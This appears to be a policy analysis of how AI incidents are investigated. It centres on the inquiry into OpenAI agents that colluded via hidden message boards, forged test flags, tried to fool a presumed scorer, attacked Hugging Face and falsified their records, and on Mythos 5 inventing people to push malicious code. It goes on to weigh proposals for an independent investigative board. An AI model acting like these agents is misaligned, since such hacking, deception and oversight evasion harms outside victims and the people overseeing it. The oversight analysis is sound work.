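After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI also invited in two nonprofits that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 and published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

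Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions they could answer:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour, a question that OpenAI added

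Everything else was out of scope, including OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. The team could not ask how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also could not investigate whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. By contrast, much of the NTSB's report on the Uber crash concerned the company's own decisions.

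Accounts differ on the dates the investigation covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July, as does *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. The full report gives 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the transcripts the team read date from 7 July or later. Both periods leave out the unauthorised message boards that agents had used since May and their takeover of more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

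### What the inquiry found

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers had, by mistake, made this impossible for perhaps 30 to 40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat.

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they all installed software from the same internal store. On 8 July an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 noticed traces of the others there and began leaving messages in folder names. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

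Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the correct answer to any task. They did not simply submit the flags, because a published paper about the test led them to think that the scoring system would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had not set up that check, but the agents spent the following days trying to fool it, and those efforts led to the attack on Hugging Face.

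About 700 agents took part in the attack. An AI-assisted review of 100 that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were seeking solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did.

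### How the findings changed

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The team began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and asked for more. By the end of the visit it had about 285 and a full copy of the message board, which arrived late on the last day. The team wrote in its first draft that it could not reach confident conclusions.

OpenAI invited the team back on 5 and 6 August, when the investigators tested how complete their evidence was. They took 100 random messages from the board, found that 15 concerned Hugging Face, and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity. The team had already asked for broader data on 3 August, but OpenAI had preferred to proceed with the existing data because collecting the rest would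 take much longer.

On the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. OpenAI had chosen them with a simple search that the investigators could check. The collection now included the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the message board, but it covered a little over 90% of that activity because many of the transcripts had gaps. The team learned only then that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. It also corrected a basic misreading, having taken "PHASEONE", an agent's name, for a stage of the agents' plan.

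If the inquiry had ended on schedule, the public report would have drawn on less than a third of the evidence and would not have mentioned successful falsification. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing the extra visits, but it could have refused, and readers would then have had only the investigators' warning that something might be missing.

### How independent was it?

METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The team's private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the published version. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

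They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledge that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. An accident board also has to get along with the companies it investigates, but it doesn't need their invitation to investigate again.

The investigators posted *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, where one reader thought the report should not be called independent because OpenAI had control over the text, and asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". Another considered it limited but much better than having only the developer's account. The second reader is right about this report, since it contains findings that embarrass OpenAI, but the first has the better argument about the arrangement, because the next developer might offer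 one visit or none. Developers can also offer far more access. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR study inside Anthropic, though it covered the pace of the company's research rather than an incident.

The investigators also depended on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts, because many ran to millions of words or word fragments. That model had carried out about 5% of the attack. It missed a large amount of data for one draft chart, and its summary of an agent's submission of malicious code to Hugging Face did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Wijk calling the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The team found no sign that the model had lied to protect the agents, but was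 not confident that it would have noticed such lies.

### When the tester investigates itself

On 28 July, the day before METR's agreement with OpenAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered an incident of its own. Its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

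In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm.

AISI designed the test, so it was investigating its own mistakes. It admitted that it had given the agents open internet access without instructing them to leave outsiders alone, and that nobody had monitored the runs in real time. It also admitted that a faulty prompt in some runs had made the task appear unsolvable by the permitted route. The list is unusually candid, but AISI also decided how much weight to give each mistake. In its first report, it said it intended to have METR do an independent review and was still working out the scope. METR does not seem to have published a review.

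The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, an arrangement of the kind Congress ended for the NTSB in 1975. It also needs developers' goodwill. It gets models through voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. In September Anthropic declined to give it Mythos 5.1 before release, and the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back other new models until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. There is no sign that the incident report caused Anthropic's decision, but an investigator that relies on developers for access has reason to worry that it could lose that access by publishing a critical report.

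On 23 October AISI (2026) published a second inquiry, into why the model had behaved as it did. This time the investigators could run the model again. They rebuilt the situation in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its work so far to make clear that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 attacked just as often with this edit. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In its reasoning, the model often dismissed the targets as simulated without good grounds.

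In a separate analysis, Anthropic restarted several models from the same point in the original transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. This is the most informative number from any of the inquiries. Anthropic and AISI each had a reason to stress the other's part in the incident, and Anthropic pointed out that the test had run without its usual safeguards. But the other models faced similar conditions and mostly did not attack, so the faults in AISI's test cannot be the whole explanation.

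### A developer searching its own records

Anthropic has also investigated incidents for which only it had the evidence. By the time it assessed the break-ins found after the Hugging Face attack, it knew of four break-ins, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner had told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

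Anthropic then searched a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. No outsider could have done this without Anthropic's help, and few would have had the computing power. The result is somewhat reassuring, but it relies on a Claude model to judge other Claude models, and METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol is a reason for some caution. The method also suits tests that should have had no internet connection. It would be less useful for the test behind the false police tip, in which the model was supposed to visit websites.

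### Proposals for a duty or a board

GovAI points out that even the EU, where OpenAI did notify the authorities, does not require an independent investigation or make developers share the lessons with one another. Its brief of September 2026, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
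3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of identifying whose agent was involved.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and spread the lessons across the industry.

The third recommendation may not need a new board. A law could make the developer hire an outside investigator, much as companies hire auditors. That would be quicker and cheaper, but the developer would still choose and pay the person judging it, unless a regulator appointed the investigator. The last recommendation would deal with the problem the NTSB had with Tesla, where nobody had to check whether the company had followed the advice.

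Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who proposed the federal board described earlier, criticise the state laws for not letting officials demand the records behind a developer's report. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, but under consumer protection law and as a prosecutor, and a company answering a prosecutor has strong reason not to volunteer information.

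Congress is considering several bills. The proposed federal board for AI-driven cyberattacks, mentioned earlier, comes closest to an accident board, though it wouldn't cover something like the false police tip. According to the Indian Express, two other bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would together create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the Kill Switch Act would require developers to report any event that killed at least ten people or did $100 million in damage. They would also have to report any loss of control, and any model that sabotaged a shutdown order or concealed its abilities or actions from monitoring.

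The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to meet at least one of those conditions. But the rule applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured test. The bill's sponsors cite the break-in as an example of the danger, but the exemption might excuse a developer from reporting a similar one. The draft is dated 13 July, before the break-in became public, which may explain the gap.

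Lawmakers have heard from the investigators. METR's president spoke at a 30 September Senate hearing on agent attacks, according to *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026).

### What access would a board need?

An AI accident board would need the right to have the model involved switched back on and tested under tight security. Anthropic and AISI could show that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to attack because they could restart it and change one thing at a time. Wijk and colleagues could only read what OpenAI's main model had already done, since the company had locked it away. Moving a model's weights to a government laboratory would create another place they could be stolen from. Using the developer's computers would probably be safer, with the board deciding which experiments to run.

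The board would also need access to staff. The METR team interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to find out how the company had put together the data it was handing over. Without such help, an outsider with a subpoena might ask for the wrong files. The party system would fit here, with the developer supplying engineers and the board writing the report. Some details, such as unfixed security holes, would have to stay secret, but the board should make the final decision on which ones, not the company under investigation.

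Limiting how the board's conclusions can be used in court would encourage engineers to speak freely. If Congress copied the rule for plane crashes, Hugging Face could still use the logs to sue OpenAI, but not the board's opinion of what caused the break-in.

The work would be expensive. METR used $400,000 of computing in six days, which is almost 3% of the CSB's annual budget. Some of the money should go toward checking the AI analysts' findings by hand and with models from a different developer.

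### Which records should developers keep?

None of these powers would help if the evidence were gone, as Boeing's was. The table lists the records an investigation would need and the problems that arose with them in 2026.

| Record | What it can show | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning | What the agents did and their stated reasons | System resets erased parts of many OpenAI transcripts, and agents falsified others |
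| The time of each action | Which agent started something and which followed | OpenAI could not supply most of the times, so METR's team had to estimate them |
| Shared storage that agents can write to | Whether agents worked together | OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained the access needed to alter it |
| The model and the exact test set-up | Whether the behaviour happens again, and under what conditions | Investigators reran Mythos 5 but not OpenAI's main model |
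| Training records | How the behaviour arose | Outside the scope of METR's inquiry |
| Security alerts and staff messages | What the company knew, and when | Also outside the scope |

The message board shows why a developer should store its logs where agents cannot reach them. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board's contents, but could not rule it out. They could have found out by comparing the board with a separate copy updated as the agents worked.

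The law would also have to set a minimum period for keeping records. An order to preserve evidence works only once somebody knows about the incident, which can take a long time. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false police tip, and OpenAI took at least six weeks to notice what its agent had done at Australia's Medicare portal. A company that deleted its test logs after 30 days would have had none left to check in either case. A six-month minimum would have covered both.

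Keeping everything that long would be expensive, and for public products it would mean storing millions of people's private conversations. Both objections are weaker for internal tests, which involve few or no customers and produced most of the incidents of 2026. Lawmakers could start with internal tests and require longer storage for public products only after an alert or a complaint.

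## Should a safety body act alone when developers or governments decline?

A safety body should be able to start asking questions about an AI incident without anyone's permission, because if it always waits for a referral, it may never examine the worst incidents. But a body that chooses its own cases may make mistakes, choose unfairly, or frighten companies into saying less. It should therefore need approval from an independent panel or a court before it forces a company to hand over records, and it should hear the company's reply before it publishes findings.

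Acting alone here means that a safety body uses its legal authority to investigate without a referral and without the consent of the developer or government involved.

### Why consent is a poor condition

An investigation could often embarrass the company or government that holds the evidence. If investigators also need its consent, the incidents with the most damaging explanations are the least likely to get an outside review. European law already relies heavily on the developer. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the provider investigates its own serious incident and, if a highly capable model was involved, also proposes what regulators should do.

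American lawmakers have struggled to get records by asking for them. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that House members asked OpenAI to hand over its internal logs of the Hugging Face break-in by 24 August and received only some of them, a week late. Representative Greg Casar complained that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" did not amount to public release.

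Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry in September and sent OpenAI 16 questions. He said the company had "redacted many important details", according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. The METR team considered the redactions largely unimportant to its conclusions. Both statements could be true, because details that reveal little about how the agents behaved may still help show whether managers ignored a warning.

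These episodes are a good argument against giving developers a veto, but they don't show that a safety body should be free of all outside checks.

Victims cannot always refer an incident themselves when developers and governments decline. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agent also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal. Such a customer may have no contract with the developer and no right to complain to its regulator. Sidhu and colleagues add that developers may be unable to detect harm spread thinly across many people, so it comes to light only if those people report it. People who each suffer a small harm have little reason to do so.

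No one else is required to piece together the whole incident either. Schwab and colleagues found that every reporting duty in their study covers only what the reporting organisation controls, such as a developer's own model or a business's own use of it. A body that can open its own cases could connect a hospital's complaint with a cloud company's report and a strange post on a website.

Delay is also a problem because AI agents can alter the evidence. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up their misbehaviour, and said developers should protect the tools that record it as carefully as other critical security systems. In a three-week test, METR and Redwood Research staff found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. If an investigator waits three months for a government to decide, agents or staff have that much longer to change or delete the logs.

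But urgency doesn't justify a full investigation. An order to preserve records would be enough at first. The company would need some storage but wouldn't have to show the investigator anything, and the order could expire after 30 days unless a panel extended it.

### Would an inquiry without consent find anything?

A thorough investigation requires extensive access from the developer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and use automated searches to find similar behaviour in the training data. METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes. An uninvited investigator could do none of this for an unreleased model. A limited inquiry could also do harm if the company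 later cited it as proof that nothing was wrong.

Investigators can answer some important questions with much less access. From a victim's logs, they may be able to establish that an agent entered a system, when it did so and what it took. They can also publish that a company with a duty to answer refused. In the Afghanistan case, the International Criminal Court's appeal judges overturned a decision that had treated expected obstruction as a reason not to investigate. Expected obstruction should not stop a safety body from investigating either, provided it lists the questions it could not answer, which will usually include why the agent acted.

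### Two kinds of mistake

Early accounts of an incident are often wrong. Perez notes that the Hugging Face break-in was first described as a single system straying in pursuit of its test objective, and later as hundreds of agents working together. An investigator who published firm conclusions in July would probably have had to withdraw some of them in August.

Perez uses an escalator accident to show that doing nothing can also be a mistake. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. But stopping an escalator for no reason can injure the people on it.

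With AI, failing to act looks like a more common mistake than acting unnecessarily. Perez used two language models to classify reports of AI harm. According to their classifications, nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents. But a collection of harmful incidents would contain few unnecessary stops, so it can't show how often people overreact.

A recent US order gives companies reason to worry. On 12 June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. It cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but no specific national security finding. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. The company objected that the weakness was narrow and already known. It agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but said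 this should happen through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

That was an order to restrict a product, which is much more drastic than an inquiry. A mistaken inquiry takes up a company's staff time and may embarrass it. The best protection against serious errors is therefore to separate investigation from orders and penalties, and to require stronger evidence as the consequences grow.

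### Unfair choices and retaliation

A body that chooses its own cases can favour allies or pursue a government's rivals. Pearce warns that anyone designing an AI treaty will have to deal with the disputes over sovereignty, regional bias and legitimacy that have troubled the International Criminal Court. An AI body would face these disputes even if it behaved perfectly, because most leading developers are American or Chinese and so most of its cases would involve those two countries.

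Another bias, which is harder to notice, is toward investigating the companies that publish the most about their own failures, because secretive competitors leave investigators little evidence.

Waiting for referrals would not remove bias, because governments also choose whom to accuse. The body could better address bias by publishing its criteria in advance and explaining why it opens or turns down each case. Critics could then check whether it had treated similar incidents differently. An outside panel could stop a badly motivated case before investigators saw a company's private records.

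Retaliation is a harder problem. The United States has imposed sanctions in response to the International Criminal Court's investigations, and developers can withhold new models from a government institute that relies on voluntary access to test them. To limit the damage, governments could fund the body several years in advance and spread its offices and bank accounts over more than one country. They could also keep investigation separate from routine model testing, so that a company could not punish a critical report by ending the tests.

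None of this would make a small organisation safe from a superpower, so it would have to choose its confrontations carefully. But if it dropped a case every time a government threatened it, governments would learn to make threats.

### Would companies share less?

Developers now disclose much that no law requires. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and extensive private information for a METR report in May 2026. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The companies might have refused to share them if each incident could have led to a compulsory investigation.

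AI companies also share some information with one another. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum that covers security flaws, threats to models and dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how much the companies use the agreement, and therefore how much sharing could be lost if a safety body acted alone.

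Openness already puts companies at a disadvantage. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) predicted in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that companies which volunteer information would attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Events since then fit the prediction. Hawley based his inquiry partly on the METR report, which existed only because OpenAI had given the researchers access. In October the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed incidents. A day earlier, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The European Commission has publicly named the same two companies as ones it questioned about incidents, but not Google, which kept quiet about Gemini's break-ins until a newspaper reported them.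 Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's incidents were worse.

There is little sign yet that companies have stopped cooperating. METR published its test of OpenAI's monitoring in October, two months after its embarrassing report on the break-in, and reviewed parts of an Anthropic risk report in October and November. This is weak evidence of continued cooperation, because the companies may have agreed to that work before August.

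A better reply to the candour objection is that a body able to open investigations on its own initiative makes silence less attractive. Suppose, for illustration, that reporting an incident costs a company $2 million in legal fees and lost business, and that being investigated after staying silent costs $10 million. Reporting is then cheaper on average if the chance of being investigated is above 20%. If the law reduces the cost of reporting to $1 million, that threshold falls to 10%. The objection is therefore strongest against a body that investigates every company that reports an incident but almost never detects unreported ones.

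### Safe harbours for early reporting

Safe harbours, which give companies some legal protection if they report early and frankly, would make openness less risky. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system, while penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting. Without those penalties, a company could submit a flattering summary and claim protection for it.

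The definition of "early" should not depend on the company's own account of when it discovered the incident. The law could limit protection to companies that report an incident before the investigator, a victim or a journalist exposes it. Competition authorities use a similar rule when they give immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess. Under such a rule, a company that suspected others had noticed its agents would have a reason to report quickly.

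The protection should also have limits. Under the US aviation scheme that NASA runs, a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a suspension, but it does not excuse crimes or accidents. An AI version could reduce fines and stop a regulator from using the report itself as evidence. It should not shield the original logs, excuse a cover-up or take away a victim's right to compensation.

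Arnold and Llerena suggest other ways to make reporting less burdensome. A company could send a short notice while it is still containing an incident and a full account afterwards. For less serious events, it could submit anonymous, combined figures.

A safe harbour's main weakness is that it binds only the government that grants it. A promise from California would not bind the European Commission, and a company with lawyers in both places would know that. In the United States, Congress could give one agency priority over the others, as Arnold and Llerena propose in an article quoted by Common Dreams, but no such arrangement exists between countries.

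The safety body should also leave punishment to others, since the threat of fines discourages people from reporting incidents to it. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning and accountability. A prosecutor could still investigate the same incident, but would have to use their own powers to obtain the evidence.

OpenAI now supports mandatory national rules on independent assessments and incident reporting, according to Business Standard. If Congress passed such rules, officials would depend less on companies' goodwill, but companies would still decide how frank to be in their reports.

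### What each stage should require

An investigation has at least three parts, which intrude on a company to different degrees. Much of the disagreement about whether a safety body should act alone comes from treating these parts as a single act.

| Act | What the body does | What should justify it | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary inquiry | Reads public evidence, collects victims' logs, asks questions and orders the preservation of records | A credible sign that an incident or a serious near miss occurred | The body alone |
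| Compelled access | Demands logs and testimony, and tests the model | Evidence that links the developer to the event, and no easier way to get the facts | An independent panel or a court |
| Published findings | States what happened and, if possible, why | Enough evidence for each statement, after the developer has had a chance to reply | The body |

European law already sets out similar steps for AI models, from requests for information to direct evaluation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that an alert from the scientific panel can also lead to an evaluation. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and says a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

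Compelled access needs outside approval partly because the investigator becomes a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to publicly available models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A body that held records of unreleased models would attract more capable thieves, so it should examine the most sensitive material on the developer's premises where it can.

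At this stage, the panel should require only evidence of unauthorised access and a plausible link to the developer. Arnold and Llerena criticise state reporting laws for requiring facts that only a report could provide, and a badly written access rule would have the same flaw. If investigators had to prove that an agent deceived its developer before they could see its transcripts, they would rarely see them.

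Publishing findings can do the most lasting damage, because a false accusation may stay with a company long after a correction. The developer should see the draft, have perhaps two weeks to answer, and have its objections printed alongside the findings. It could ask the body to remove trade secrets or details of an unfixed security flaw, but the body should make the final decision. If investigators never got access to internal records, they should not publish conclusions about motives or management.

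### Who should be able to start a case?

There are four main ways to design the trigger for a full investigation. In each design, the body could still make preliminary inquiries.

| Trigger | Closest existing example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral by one named party, such as the developer's government | The UN Security Council's power to refer non-members to the International Criminal Court | Few cases, with political support | One party can block everything |
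| Any one referral from a list of parties | A challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty | A single victim state can act | More false alarms, and the referrer is exposed to retaliation |
| Several referrals | The EU scientific panel's alert, which needs a majority of its members | Fewer false alarms, and shared political risk | Slow, and easy to obstruct |
| The body's own initiative, with outside authorisation | The International Criminal Court's prosecutor, who needs the judges' permission | No outsider has to make an accusation | The body itself becomes the target |

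A rule that requires several referrals would be hard to apply because nobody has settled when one incident ends and another begins, a question Sidhu and colleagues raise. If Hugging Face, the Australian government and a customer of Modal all complain about OpenAI's agents, OpenAI could argue that each complaint concerns a different incident and that no incident has a second referral. The rule would need to let investigators combine complaints that appear to share a cause.

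The referrers should also have different sources of information, since five governments relying on the same news reports would add little to one another. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for employees, with separate ones for groups such as pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. A useful list of referrers for AI might include affected governments, cloud companies, contracted testers and employees' representatives.

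Investigations could also be automatic. A reader of the METR report suggested on the forum LessWrong that they be compulsory for incidents above a set severity, much as accident boards investigate plane crashes without a referral. This would leave less room for favouritism. But the developer may be the only one who knows how severe an AI incident is, whereas a plane crash is obvious to anyone.

### An illustrative calculation

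An example with invented numbers shows how these rules trade missed incidents against false alarms. Suppose five parties can make referrals, and each independently refers a real incident with probability 0.3 and a false one with probability 0.05. The chance that all five miss a real incident is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so requiring only one referral would catch about 83% of real incidents.

Now suppose that pressure from a developer or government silences all five in 40% of real cases. The one-referral rule then catches only 50% of real cases. Finally, suppose the body can also open cases itself after an outside panel checks them, and that it opens 30% of real cases and 5% of false ones this way.

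| Rule | Real incidents opened, without pressure | Real incidents opened, with pressure | False incidents opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named referrer | 30% | 18% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 83% | 50% | 23% |
| Any two of five | 47% | 28% | 2% |
| Any one of five, or own initiative | 88% | 65% | 26% |
| Any two of five, or own initiative | 63% | 50% | 7% |

Under pressure, a rule that requires two referrals but lets the body also act on its own initiative catches as many real incidents as a rule that requires one referral and doesn't let it do so. It also leads to less than a third as many investigations of false alarms, so a body with little money might prefer it. A body more worried about missing disasters would accept a single referral and screen out false alarms with an inexpensive preliminary inquiry.

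The number of false alarms also depends on how many suspected incidents are real. If 20 of 100 suspected incidents are real and nobody applies pressure, investigators would open about 17 real cases and 18 false ones under the one-referral rule, and about 9 real cases and 2 false ones under the two-referral rule.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions:

- **The referrers decide independently.** If all five follow the same source and act together, the one-referral and two-referral rules both open 30% of real incidents and 5% of false ones. A second referral then adds nothing.
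- **Pressure does not affect the body.** If the same pressure also silences the body, own initiative raises the one-referral rule's catch from 50% only to 53%, instead of 65%. Secure funding and independent leadership matter more than the wording of the trigger.
- **Referrers are fairly willing to act.** No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, although any member can. If each referrer reported only 2% of real incidents, the one-referral rule would catch about 10% even without pressure, and own initiative would raise that to 37%.
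- **The pressure is moderate.** If it silenced referrers in 80% of cases, the one-referral rule would catch 17% of real incidents, or 42% with own initiative.
- **Pressure silences only real reports.** If it also suppressed false ones, the false-alarm figures would be lower.

A new law could also change the number of referrers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, describes the proposed FRONTIER Act as a bill that would require incident reports and independent audits but override state law in three areas. If such a law left three referrers instead of five, then without pressure the one-referral rule would catch 66% of incidents and the two-referral rule 22%.

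A body might open 65% of real cases but get enough evidence to solve only a few of them.

### A developer that denies an incident

Suppose the Perth hospital from the earlier example traces the agent that altered its prescriptions to a developer in San Francisco, and the developer says the agent was not its own.

The case would probably go no further if only the American government could refer it. Under the one-referral rule, Australia could start it alone. If two referrals were required, the case might not be opened, because no patient was hurt and no other country has an obvious interest. If the body could act on its own initiative, it could open the case after reading about it in the news, even if the Australian government preferred not to upset an American company.

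The body should first order the developer and its cloud provider to preserve their records. It could then ask the developer only whether any of its agents connected to the hospital's address during the ten minutes when the prescriptions changed. The developer could answer without revealing how its model works, and the body could check the answer against the cloud provider's records.

If the records matched, the body would have good grounds to ask the panel for access to the agent's transcripts. If they did not, the body could publicly clear the developer. That would be far more convincing than the developer's own denial, so an honest company might welcome the inquiry.

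If the developer refuses to answer, the body could publish what the hospital's logs show and state that the developer had a duty to reply and did not. It should not conclude that the agent belonged to the developer, because someone else could have used the same cloud service. Australia could still restrict the developer's products until it cooperated, though this would work only if the developer sold something there.

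In this kind of case, one referral or the body's own initiative should be enough to start an investigation. The first steps take few resources and can quickly expose a mistake.

### A powerful state that refuses to discuss a military incident

Suppose a large country's AI-guided drone leaves an exercise area and sinks a fishing boat in a smaller neighbour's waters, killing four people. The large country says it does not comment on military operations.

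The body would first have to check that its mandate covers military systems, which most AI laws and both of the UN's AI bodies exclude. If its mandate doesn't cover them, the body should not investigate. Exceeding its legal powers would give the large country a sound reason to reject the findings, and other governments might withdraw their support. The body could still tell the neighbour how to preserve the wreckage for an investigator with the right authority.

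If the mandate covers the incident, a rule that relies on one named referrer is likely to fail, particularly if the large country can block the referral. The neighbour could refer the case alone, but it may depend on the large country for trade or energy. A joint referral would share the risk, as it did when 39 states referred the war in Ukraine to the International Criminal Court, but few incidents attract that much support. If the safety body could open an investigation on its own initiative, the neighbour would not have to make the accusation. An outside panel with members from many countries should authorise the investigation, so that the large country could not easily dismiss it as one rival's project.

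In a preliminary inquiry, investigators could examine the wreckage, interview survivors and study radar and satellite records, much as the Dutch did after flight MH17 was destroyed. With luck, they could establish what type of drone hit the boat and where it came from.

An attempt to compel access would almost certainly fail. The body should still request access and record any refusal. It could also propose that experts with security clearance read the drone's logs at a military site and report only whether its software caused it to leave the exercise area. A government that believed the cause was innocent might accept.

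Without those logs, the body could still publish its findings about the drone and the deaths, which might help the families claim compensation. But it could not tell whether the software or an officer chose the boat as a target, so it might not be able to show that this was an AI incident.
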